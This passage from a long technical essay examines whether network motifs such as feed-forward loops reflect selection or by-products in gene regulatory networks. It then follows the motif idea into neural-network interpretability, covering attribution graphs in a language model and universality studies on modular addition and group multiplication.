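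It makes a good case that the loops did not arise by copying whole circuits. The inference to optimal design is much weaker, because loops that arose one at a time through random mutation would also have independent origins. Independent origins are evidence for selection only if mutation alone would have produced fewer loops, so the argument still depends on the null model.

The test could also fail to detect that new patterns came from duplicating a single gene. Suppose a regulator has ten targets and a mutation copies the regulator. The two copies initially control the same ten targets, and any two of those targets form a bi-fan with the two regulators, so one mutation creates 45 bi-fans. If the ten targets are unrelated, the test counts all 45 as independent.

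Conant and Wagner checked whether a regulator was more likely to belong to a type of circuit if one of its duplicates did, and found no significant tendency. They interpret this as a sign that duplicated regulators quickly acquire new interactions. But the data included only 22 regulators in *E. coli* and 112 in yeast, so the check could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### When a loop is worth having

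Selection favors the FFL only where cells with the loop grow better than cells with a simpler circuit. In *Environmental selection of the feed-forward loop circuit in gene-regulation networks*, Dekel, Mangan and Alon (2005) used a cost-benefit analysis to work out these conditions for the coherent loop that delays the start of production.

A simplified calculation shows how such an analysis works. Suppose a sugar appears in pulses. Making the enzyme to digest it costs the cell c per minute, and the benefit at each moment is proportional to the amount of enzyme present. If the enzyme accumulates steadily while the sugar lasts, a pulse of D minutes gives a directly regulated gene a net benefit of

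−cD + bD²/2

where b measures how useful the accumulating enzyme is. The cost starts at once but the benefit takes time to build up, so pulses shorter than 2c/b do more harm than good. An FFL with a delay of T minutes avoids any response to pulses shorter than T, and treats longer ones as if they had lasted only D − T minutes.

Let c be 10 and b be 1, so that a pulse has to last 20 minutes to be worthwhile, and let the delay be 10 minutes. In a 10-minute pulse, the simple circuit loses 50 units and the FFL loses none. In a 60-minute pulse, the simple circuit gains 1,200 units and the FFL gains 750. If these are the only two kinds of pulse, the FFL does better only when more than 90 percent of them are short. If all of them are short, a cell without the enzyme does just as well as one with the FFL.

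Dekel and colleagues found a similar but more general result, that selection favors the FFL when pulse lengths vary enough to include both short and long pulses. This implies that genes whose signals rarely come in short pulses should not have the loop. The result is conditional, so explaining why *E. coli* has so many FFLs would require measuring how long the relevant signals last where the bacterium lives and how much the delay reduces its fitness there.

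### Loops as a by-product of duplication

In *Feed-Forward Loop Circuits as a Side Effect of Genome Evolution* (2006), Otto Cordero and Paulien Hogeweg argued that FFLs could become common without any such advantage. They simulated genomes in which genes and binding sites duplicate, disappear and mutate at random, with no selection for what the network does. Hogeweg's lecture slides, *Genome evolution* (2025), describe the resulting network structure as similar to that of yeast, with hubs and FFLs.

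According to the slides, random mutation also differs from randomization. The usual null model swaps the targets of two arrows, which doesn't happen in a genome. When a mutation duplicates a gene, the copy inherits the original's binding sites and therefore its incoming arrows. If the gene is Z in an FFL, the copy immediately forms a second FFL with the same X and Y. Swapping breaks up such clusters, so they look nonrandom even though a random process created them.

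Real networks do have clusters of this kind. Konagurthu and Lesk, in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, found that 961 of the 997 FFLs in a yeast network share both regulators with at least one other FFL. Bi-fans cluster too. *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity* traces 68 percent of the bi-fans in a yeast network to 442 arrays, each a pair of regulators with unusually many shared targets. The arrays contain about 125,000 bi-fans. That is an average of 283 per array, which two regulators can produce with only 24 or 25 shared targets. Evolution therefore only had to produce a few hundred pairs of regulators with overlapping targets to create all of these bi-fans.

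Clusters are consistent with duplication but don't prove it, because selection could also place many unrelated genes under the same two regulators if the cell needs them at the same time. Duplication of target genes can't be the whole explanation, since Conant and Wagner found so few loops that were copies of one another.

*The impact of whole genome duplications on the human gene regulatory networks* reports a strong excess of feed-forward loops (FFLs) that involve pairs of human genes from ancient whole-genome duplications. FFLs whose duplicated regulators come from smaller duplications are about as common as the null model predicts. Duplications of any size produce extra copies, so duplication alone does not explain the difference. The study attributes it to different evolutionary constraints on the two groups of genes, which suggests that mutation created the loops and selection influenced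 which survived.

### Motifs as spandrels

Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde also published their criticism in 2006, in *Are network motifs the spandrels of cellular complexity?* A spandrel is the roughly triangular space between two neighboring arches. Resting a dome on arches creates these spaces whether or not the builders want them. At San Marco in Venice, mosaics fill the spaces so well that a visitor might think the builders made the arches to hold the mosaics. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used the word for features of organisms that arise as by-products of something else.

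According to Solé and Valverde, common motifs could be a similar side effect of the way genomes grow. A diagram in *Convergent Evolutionary Paths in Biological and Technological Networks* shows how duplicating nodes and adding links can produce three common motifs from a very simple network in a few steps. *Evolving complexity* (2019) extends the argument to software and ecological networks, and calls for seriously reconsidering whether selection is a main driver of network evolution. Valverde, Piñero and colleagues apply the argument to networks of cooperating species in *The architecture of mutualistic networks as an evolutionary spandrel*. They note that some critics find the architectural analogy inappropriate, but they keep the idea of a pattern that isn't an adaptation.

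Like the simulated networks of Artzy-Randrup and colleagues, this is a persuasive reason not to infer selection from counts alone. Selection may still have acted in the history of real cells, because two different processes can produce the same excess.

A loop that arose by accident can still be useful, for example by delaying activation of the arabinose genes, and selection may then preserve it. The spandrel hypothesis is therefore compatible with the experiments by Alon's group, because it concerns why loops are so common rather than what particular loops do today.

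### Simulated evolution with and without selection

A more direct test is to let networks evolve both with and without selection for the proposed function. Xiong, Lancaster and colleagues (2019) did this in *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology*, using a detailed simulation with parameters mostly from yeast. The simulated genes have regulatory DNA sequences that mutate, duplicate and disappear, and the numbers of RNA and protein molecules fluctuate randomly. A network's fitness depends on how it controls one target gene in two environments. In one, the signal stays on and the target's protein is beneficial, while in the other, the signal lasts only ten minutes and the protein is harmful.

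Coherent FFLs with three activating arrows and an AND rule evolved in many of the runs that reached high fitness, but rarely in the others. Xiong and colleagues then ran three controls, one without selection, one without short signals, and one in which responding to a short signal did no harm beyond the resources used to make the protein. FFLs with an AND rule were much rarer in all three. When the researchers broke the AND rule in successful networks by adding a binding site, the networks responded slightly better to lasting signals but worse to short ones, and their overall fitness fell.

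This is the best evidence that selection for filtering can produce the loop, and that in this model mutation and general selection for responding to signals are not enough to do so. It does not show that real cells experienced that selection. Xiong and colleagues began with the easiest case they could devise, in which the signal could act directly on the target and only the target gene could evolve an AND rule.

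They then allowed the signal to act on the target only through other regulators. Another solution appeared, the bi-parallel pattern, which they call a diamond. The signal activates two regulators that both activate the target. The two paths are equally long, but one regulator's protein breaks down quickly and reaches its final level early, while the other responds slowly. With an AND rule, the target turns on only after the slower one responds, so the diamond filters out short signals without the wiring of an FFL. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* similarly attributes the FFL's main behaviors to the difference in delay between its two paths and to the input rule.

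Diamonds evolved even more often when there were no short external signals. Random fluctuations inside the cell can briefly produce a regulator without a signal, but a diamond with an AND rule responds only if both regulators are present. FFLs with an AND rule did not evolve to filter out these fluctuations, possibly because their two regulators are not independent. An accidental burst of the first can switch on the second.

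These results create a problem for motif counts, because diamonds are not over-represented in the transcription networks of bacteria or yeast. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this partly depends on what counts as a node. Their model treats the signal at the top of the diamond as a transcription factor, but real external signals are not transcription factors, so a map of gene regulation would leave them out. If a diamond had an additional arrow between its two regulators, the map would show only an FFL. Berg and Lässig (2004), in *Local graph alignment and motif search in biological networks*, had already argued that circuits with related functions need not have identical wiring, and searched *E. coli* for families of similar patterns instead. Their method compares patterns with the same number of nodes, so it would still not group a diamond with an FFL.

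The simulation also produced FFLs that did not filter anything. A regulator in the model recognizes a sequence of eight DNA letters and binds weakly if two do not match. A random sequence has a probability of about 0.0038 of being a weak site, and a gene's regulatory region has 137 possible positions in two orientations, so each regulator has about one weak site per gene by chance. These sites add arrows that make little difference to the cell but complete many FFLs. FFLs without an AND rule appeared in the controls and mostly disappeared when the researchers ignored weak sites.

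The AND rule and the strength of binding therefore separated the evolved filters from the accidental loops, and a list of arrows contains neither. A count of FFLs in a real network includes both filters and accidental loops. RegulonDB's requirement that binding change the target's activity should remove many of the weakest arrows, but it does not indicate the input rule.

At least one laboratory experiment has shown selection acting on a natural loop. In yeast, the activator GAT1 and the repressor DAL80 belong to an incoherent FFL that controls a gene for taking up ammonium. In *An incoherent feedforward loop facilitates adaptive tuning of gene expression*, Hong, Brandt and colleagues grew yeast for many generations with very little ammonium, and selection repeatedly favored mutations in the part of GAT1 that binds DNA. This is evidence that selection can adjust the strength of a loop's connections,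 but it does not show how the loop arose, because the yeast already had it when the experiment began.

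## Motifs carried over to artificial neural networks

*Zoom In*, a 2020 interpretability essay by Olah and colleagues on image-recognition networks, took the term "motif" from systems biology and credits biology for the idea. Nick Cammarata, a co-author, made the connection. The essay defines a circuit motif as "a recurring, abstract pattern found in circuits." But it identified motifs by studying what individual neurons respond to, and did not compare how often they occur with how often they would occur by chance.

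The essay makes a separate claim, called universality, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues called this claim speculative and their evidence for it anecdotal. They compared their three main claims to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. The evidence for universality came mainly from two kinds of feature that appeared in four networks with different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). Curve detectors respond to curved lines at a particular angle, and high-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and coarse detail on the other. Some low-level features also formed in models trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet, the usual collection of labeled photographs.

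All of this evidence is about features. Olah and colleagues wrote that establishing that circuits are universal would require finding the same features in several layers of several models, and then showing that the same weights connect them. Even matching the features is difficult, because different detectors can be highly correlated. For example, a detector for fur texture and one for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same pictures.

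Olah and colleagues thought the study of circuits could survive without universality, but with different aims. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that applies to every model. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models and hope these stop changing every year.

### Symmetry as a circuit motif

The most developed example of a circuit motif is equivariance, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, studied mostly in InceptionV1. This network has a family of ten curve detectors that respond to the same curve at ten different angles. If someone rotates the image by a tenth of a turn, each detector's activity passes to the next one in the family. In symbols,

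f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is a patch of the image and f(x) is the list of the ten detectors' activities. On the left side of the equation, g rotates the patch, and on the right, it shifts every entry in the list by one place. The equation holds only approximately in a real network.

The weights have the same symmetry. Earlier curve detectors excite a later one if they prefer the same angle and inhibit it if they prefer the opposite angle. For a later detector that prefers a different angle, the whole pattern of weights rotates to match. The network also uses the kind of weight pattern that builds the high-low frequency detectors, but with inputs and outputs swapped. Several detectors for a green-purple boundary, each at a different angle, combine into one that responds to a green spot surrounded by purple, whatever the angle.

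*Zoom In* describes two other motifs. In "unioning over cases", separate pathways detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads, inhibit each other, and then feed a detector that responds to both. In superposition, the network spreads a feature for cars across neurons that mainly detect dogs, probably to save neurons.

One has to know what the neurons detect to see that their weights rotate, so a diagram of unlabeled arrows would not reveal any of these motifs. Alon's group counted patterns first and looked for their functions afterwards, whereas Olah and colleagues started from the functions. They therefore did not have to infer a pattern's function from its abundance, which is weak evidence, but their approach does not explain why the pattern recurs. An obvious possible cause is the training images, in which edges and curves occur at every angle. Olah and colleagues found that rotated copies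 become less prominent in the middle layers, where mirror-image pairs are common. This fits the explanation, since animals and objects in photographs often face left or right but are rarely upside down. One could test the explanation by training networks on images in which curves occur at only a few angles, but not by rewiring the network at random.

Olah and colleagues trained a network in which they forced half of the neurons to have 16 rotated copies. It learned many of the same families as InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, boundaries and the direction of fur. They regard this as a successful prediction, although the network classified images very poorly because they had not tried to tune it.

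### The case for understandable parts

John Wentworth's *Book Review*, which discusses the second edition of Alon's textbook, gives a more general reason to look for recurring circuits. Wentworth used to argue that we had no reason to expect organisms or deep neural networks to have a structure humans could understand, since nobody designed either to be understood. Alon's book, whose main message is that biological systems "contain an inherent simplicity", was a major reason Wentworth's view changed.

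Wentworth's evidence includes the number of feed-forward loops (FFLs) in *E. coli*. The review reports 42, compared with 1.7 ± 1.3 in random networks. That random count matches networks without fixed degrees, so the comparison makes the excess look several times larger than it is under the stricter test, which uses random networks with fixed degrees.

The rest of the argument, which does not depend on counting, is that some problems cells face seem to have very few solutions. For example, a ribosome, which builds proteins, has to select the correct molecule from others that bind almost as well. After a molecule binds, the ribosome uses energy for an irreversible step and then waits, which gives incorrect molecules time to fall off. Both the delay and the energy are necessary to reduce the error rate. Wentworth also describes a computer search for ways to lay out tissues reliably in an embryo.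 Only a few small regions of the parameter space worked, and all of them used a similar mechanism.

This is the stronger part of the case because it explains why systems with separate histories would arrive at the same design. But a textbook tends to include problems that biologists have solved, so its examples may be unusually simple. It is also unclear whether predicting text has as few good solutions as these problems do.

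### A feed-forward loop between Dallas and Austin

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic later identified one of Alon's motifs in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model the company released in 2024 (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They used attribution graphs, which show how strongly a model's internal features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They obtained the features by training a substitute for the model's MLP layers. The substitute has 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognizable.

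Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features that promote naming a capital, activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of the token "Austin". The Texas features also raise that score directly. This is an FFL in which Texas is X, "say Austin" is Y and the output "Austin" is Z. All three arrows are positive, so the loop is coherent, a term for which Lindsey and colleagues cite Alon's taxonomy. They also found direct positive connections from Dallas to Austin.

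Suppressing the Dallas features in the model itself weakened the Texas features, barely changed the features for naming a capital, and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the Texas features and activating California features from a similar prompt about Oakland led the model to answer "Sacramento".

These experiments are good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step about the state. They do not test whether the loop matters as a unit, because suppressing the Texas features affects both the direct and the indirect path. Testing the loop would require blocking one path at a time and comparing the results.

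The loop also can't delay a response the way the arabinose loop does, because a feature in an attribution graph has a single value for each token position and does not build up over time. At the output, the contributions of the two paths add up. If Z is another feature, it becomes active only when its summed inputs pass a threshold, so it can behave like an AND or an OR gate depending on the weights. Lindsey and colleagues interpret the direct path from Dallas to Austin as a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning. That interpretation is plausible, but a shortcut is a different function from any that Alon's group measured.

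Lindsey and colleagues mention the FFL among several structures they noticed while studying many graphs, but they did not test whether it occurs more often in those graphs than in randomized ones. Their sample is also selective, since the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Lindsey and colleagues grouped features with related meanings by hand and drew each group as one node, which could create additional FFLs. For example, one Dallas feature might influence only the Texas features and another only the output. Neither has both arrows that an FFL requires, but the combined node does.

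### An early count in a trained network

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), Olah pointed out an obstacle to counting motifs in neural networks. The traditional method relies on very sparse graphs, and Olah asked whether neural networks had "something analogous". In the *E. coli* network of 2002, arrows connect fewer than 0.6 percent of pairs of nodes. In a standard neural network, each neuron has a weight to every neuron in the next layer, so the wiring is the same before and after training. To get a sparse graph, researchers have to decide which weights are large enough to count as arrows.

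In *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019) made such a count in a network with layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 neurons. If every connection is included, the first two layers alone contain 465 × 190 = 88,350 bi-fans, regardless of what the network has learned. Zambra and colleagues therefore treated weights close to zero as absent and sorted the rest by strength and sign. They trained the network on two artificial classification tasks, with three methods for setting the initial weights, and used standard motif software to calculate Z-scores.

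Zambra and colleagues found that two four-node patterns, which they call the diamond and the bi-parallel, were the most significant in all cases. In earlier work, both names refer to a pattern in which one node acts on another through two intermediate nodes. Zambra and colleagues noted that these patterns are also common in the signaling networks of cells, and suggested that both kinds of network might process information in similar ways.

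A serious problem for this interpretation is that the same two patterns were already the most significant before training under two of the three initialization methods. Those methods produce larger initial weights, so more connections pass the threshold. The network also learned faster with them. Zambra and colleagues tentatively attribute the faster learning to the motifs, but the larger weights might explain both the faster learning and the patterns' significance before training.

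The layered design may also favor these patterns. If random swaps ignore the layers, they can connect two neurons in the same layer or link the input directly to the output. Patterns that fit into successive layers could then look over-represented even in an untrained network. Zambra and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture might account for their motifs, and that they chose the threshold by rules of thumb. They propose starting from weights that make these patterns rare and testing whether training creates them. Their count of six-node patterns did not clearly support the idea that larger motifs are built from the smaller ones.

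### Loops that the architecture creates

Zambra and colleagues could not have found an FFL, because all of their connections run between adjacent layers. If X connects to Y and Y to Z, then Z is two layers after X, so X cannot connect directly to Z as an FFL requires. The circuits in *Zoom In* have the same restriction by definition.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that an arrow in an attribution graph can run from a feature to any feature in a later layer, at the same token position or a later one. Each arrow combines all the routes between the two features through attention heads and the residual stream. No arrow runs backward, so any three features that are all linked to one another form a feed-forward loop. If the arrows' directions were random, a quarter of these triangles would be feedback loops.

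Before any arrows are removed, FFLs are therefore nearly everywhere. Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active features at each token position. If these are spread evenly over the 17 layers of features in their smaller model, a single position can contain almost 140,000 FFLs, provided no influence is exactly zero. This number depends on the architecture and the number of active features, but little on what the model is computing.

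Removing weak arrows makes the graph readable, but not sparse by biological standards. Ameisen and colleagues keep the features responsible for roughly 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the arrows responsible for about 98 percent of what remains. They call these thresholds arbitrary. The procedure typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500. Because the number of possible pairs falls about a hundredfold, the share of pairs that are connected falls only about fivefold. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. With 300 nodes and 20,000 arrows, 45 percent of the pairs would be connected. Even if those arrows were placed at random, all pointing forward, they would form about 400,000 feed-forward loops.

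Pruning also favors feed-forward loops (FFLs). It keeps features because they influence one output, and many of them have a direct arrow to it. Whenever two such features are connected to each other, they form an FFL with the output. Degree-preserving randomization accounts for some of this effect, because the output keeps all of its incoming arrows, but the usual version ignores the forward order.

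A simple example shows how much the order can matter. In a network of 300 nodes in a fixed sequence, each earlier node connects to each later one with a probability of 0.1. The network has an average of 4,455 FFLs, although its random connections favor no pattern. If random swaps preserve the degrees but not the sequence, the formula of Itzkovitz and colleagues predicts only about 3,920. The original average is 14 percent higher, which would pass the 10 percent minimum that Alon's group used. If the randomized counts have a standard deviation of about √3,920, or 63, the Z-score is between 8 and 9. In *E. coli*, ignoring the order probably matters much less, since most of the randomized networks have no feedback loops either.

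The same calculation predicts about 330 feedback loops and 50 two-way connections in each randomized network. The original has none of either, so a motif program would list both as rarer than chance. If the swaps had preserved the forward order, the randomized networks would have none either, and the Z-scores would be undefined (zero divided by zero). If an analysis finds feedback loops or two-way connections "depleted" in attribution graphs, its random networks must have broken the forward order, which also makes its Z-score for the FFL unreliable.

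This check is becoming more useful because motifs are now easy to count. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced Circuit-Motifs, a tool by Michael J. Kenney that applies motif analysis to attribution graphs. It works with graphs from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools.

A suitable null model would allow a swap only if both new arrows run to a later layer and neither runs to an earlier token. An excess of FFLs under this stricter model could still have several causes. Features about Texas might all influence one another because they concern the same subject, much as neighboring neurons in a worm connect because they are close. The excess could also come from repeated features, since Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active at several nearby tokens, with similar incoming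 and outgoing arrows each time. If such a feature is Y in an FFL and appears at five positions, the graph can contain five FFLs that represent one relationship, much as gene duplication multiplies loops.

The method used to extract features also affects the number of FFLs. Lindsey and colleagues used features that can write to all later layers, and note that this makes connections across many layers much more prominent. Lin and colleagues describe newer graphs that include attention features as nodes. In these graphs, a path through an attention feature can replace a single direct arrow, so the number of FFLs can change even though the model is the same.

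Models with sparse weights may come closer to what Olah was looking for. Lin and colleagues released a viewer for an OpenAI transformer that writes Python code. Many of the model's weights are exactly zero, so researchers could count patterns in the remaining weights without choosing a threshold after training. They would still need random networks that respect the order of the layers for comparison, and the result would apply to a model that its developers deliberately trained to be sparse.

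## Small networks trained on the same arithmetic

Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for universality. A stricter test needs a task that researchers understand completely and networks small enough to train many times. The usual task is modular addition, in which the total starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. A clock has a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With a modulus of 113, there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums, so a researcher can check a network on every one.

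### Adding numbers as angles

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. The network turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so the numbers from 0 to 112 go around a circle k times. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with the identity

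cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. Each possible answer c then gets the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. Starting again at 113 needs no extra step, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle through k full circles.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbors on the circle. A wrong answer one step away always scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. Which wrong answers come this close depends on the frequency k, so the network adds the scores from several frequencies, and only the right answer scores high on all of them. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) warns against speaking of "the" addition circuit because the circuit consists of parallel computations that are each ambiguous alone.

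Nothing in the task determines which frequencies a network should use. Frequencies k and 113 − k give the same cosines, and sines that differ only in sign, so there are 56 usable ones. If a network ends up with five of them, the number of possible sets is

(56 × 55 × 54 × 53 × 52) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 3,819,816

If all sets of frequencies were equally likely, two trained copies would share no frequencies, and therefore no features, 61 percent of the time, even though they would use the same method.

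Some of this variety comes only from how the numbers are labeled. Multiplying every number by the same constant, modulo 113, preserves addition but changes the frequencies, and a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other. Each set of five frequencies is therefore equivalent to 55 others. Counting equivalent sets as one leaves 68,211 distinct sets.

### Strong and weak universality

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the test to other groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Examples include numbers under modular addition and S5, the 120 ways of shuffling five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

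Mathematicians can represent a group by matrices, one for each element, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the elements. These representations are built from irreducible ones, which do not split into smaller ones. For modular addition, the irreducible representations are rotations, and each frequency is one representation. S5 has six besides the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every element. The smallest of the six, called sign, depends only on whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. The others use matrices with four, five or six rows.

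Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them, and score each answer c by

trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. It is largest for the identity matrix, and the product equals the identity when c is correct. For rotations, the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the method for modular addition is a special case.

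They examined one S5 network in detail. Of its 128 neurons, 7 dealt with the sign representation, 119 dealt with a four-row representation called standard, and 2 were always off. The scores predicted from these two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's logits, and deleting the rest of the logits did no harm. Deleting the part of the neurons' activity that corresponds to the product of the two standard matrices raised the loss (the error that training minimizes) from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

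Strong universality is the hypothesis that the same features and circuits form in all similarly trained models. Weak universality is the hypothesis that models follow common principles but may each implement them somewhat arbitrarily. Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found signs of the algorithm they proposed in all of them, but the representations the networks learned varied. Across 50 seeds on S5, most networks learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned more, and the order in which they appeared also varied. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that weak universality holds here and strong universality does not.

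No network trained on S5 learned the six-row representation, and the standard representation was much more common than standard-sign, which also has four rows. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations with fewer rows, but that preference would not explain a difference between two representations of the same size.

### A rival algorithm for the same networks

The case for weak universality depends on having identified the algorithm correctly. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup for S5 and S6 but found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are just 1 and −1.

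In their account, each neuron helps answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 1 to place 5. The answer is yes if the first shuffle moves that card to some place k and the second moves the card in place k to place 5. The neuron's input from the first shuffle is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where the card in place 1 goes. Its input from the second is one of the same five numbers with the sign reversed, depending on which place the card moved to place 5 comes from. The two inputs cancel exactly when these places match. The answers to the 25 questions of this kind identify the combined shuffle. For each question, the 24 shuffles with the answer yes form a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the whole group.

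Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. More than 99 percent of the neurons responded more uniformly within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group, and for most of them the variation within cosets was almost zero. The neurons use ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, so on the coset account each neuron misses half of the mismatches, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help. The replacement did lower the loss.

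Most of the evidence that these networks multiply matrices is also consistent with them counting cosets. If a network counts how many cosets the product and a candidate answer share, its logits will correlate with the trace even though it never computes one.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. The matrices of the standard representation move five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions just as the shuffles move five cards. Wu and colleagues found that a neuron's weights depend on where the matrices take one of these points. The weights therefore come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. Both teams had described individual neurons correctly without fully explaining how the neurons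 work together.

This also explains the preference that puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points. The standard representation needs at least five points and so 25 neurons, while standard-sign needs ten points and 100 neurons. Across all the representations of S5, networks more often learn those that need fewer points.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy, but a good explanation should make a faster check possible. On 100 networks trained on S5, the program based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the networks without a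 guarantee deviated from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of points. The program based on the coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network, although Wu and colleagues accept that they may have translated that explanation too pessimistically.

*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes the two accounts as unified, which is right about the mathematics of a single neuron but too strong for whole circuits. All 100 networks had both properties seen earlier, but only about half fitted the fuller explanation, so the individual neurons in these networks are more alike than the ways they combine.

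Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions, such as swapping the two inputs' embeddings, on a network to which the coset explanation could not apply. The effects were in the same direction as before, which shows that an intervention's results can match an explanation's predictions even when the explanation is wrong.

### Clocks and pizzas

In gene regulation, one wiring can have several behaviors. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found the reverse in modular addition, where networks reach the same perfect accuracy by different procedures. They called the method of adding angles the clock. It requires multiplying one number's cosine and sine by the other's, which attention can do. The alternative, the pizza, starts from the same circle but averages the two points:

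midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the direction of the line gives the answer. The factor in front can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the center, but taking absolute values removes this ambiguity, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The resulting score is

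|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the inputs and is zero when they are opposite each other. On a circle of 12 numbers, 1 and 7 average to the center, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in a network with constant attention and modulus 59. Its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent when they kept only one circle of its embeddings, and to 91.4 percent when they kept three. A comparable network with ordinary attention still had 100 percent accuracy with three circles. The pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the logits for single circles of the constant-attention network, while the clock formula explained 75 percent.

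As the strength of attention increased between these two extremes, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. Some networks might combine the two procedures, using one on some circles and the other on the rest.

This comparison also leaves out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers, met their strict criterion for circular embeddings. Some of the others had embeddings shaped partly like a line or a three-dimensional curve, which the team did not analyze in detail.

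### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and coset circuits are all versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and the two cosets share only one number.

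A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate ones. At frequency 17, moving one place around the circle means adding 7, because 17 × 7 is 1 modulo 59. The numbers within two places of 0 are therefore 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14, which form an approximate coset. A neuron with that frequency responds to a block like this one. Different frequencies give different blocks, which overlap at the right answer.

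They also derived how many random frequencies are enough. Suppose that the network adds up m cosines, so that the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, every wrong answer falls short by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, a 90 percent probability and a margin of one tenth, six frequencies suffice. Squaring the modulus to 12,769 raises the number only to ten. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

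Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception to the prediction, because they learn all of the roughly n/2 frequencies. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces these to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. They extend the idea to shuffles only by citing the coset circuits of Stander and colleagues, and they did not test the groups in between.

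Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and disputed that clocks and pizzas differ in the way Zhong and colleagues described. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to each group together. In both kinds of network, including the original trained models, these inputs formed nearly the same flat disc, the shape produced by averaging pairs of points on a circle. In networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, the inputs formed a torus, the surface of a ring. Because the disc is a linear projection of the torus, the researchers argue that all these networks belong to one family.

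This is good evidence that the first layers of clock and pizza networks are more alike than their different names suggest. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the logits and gradients still stand, since those also depend on the rest of the network. The torus is also an easy standard to meet. Its coordinates are the cosines and sines of the two inputs, so any network that places its inputs on circles and combines them linearly will fit. It does exclude the clock's cos(w(a + b)), which is not a linear combination of those coordinates. McCracken and colleagues found such terms in the later layers of deeper transformers.

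### Why copies differ

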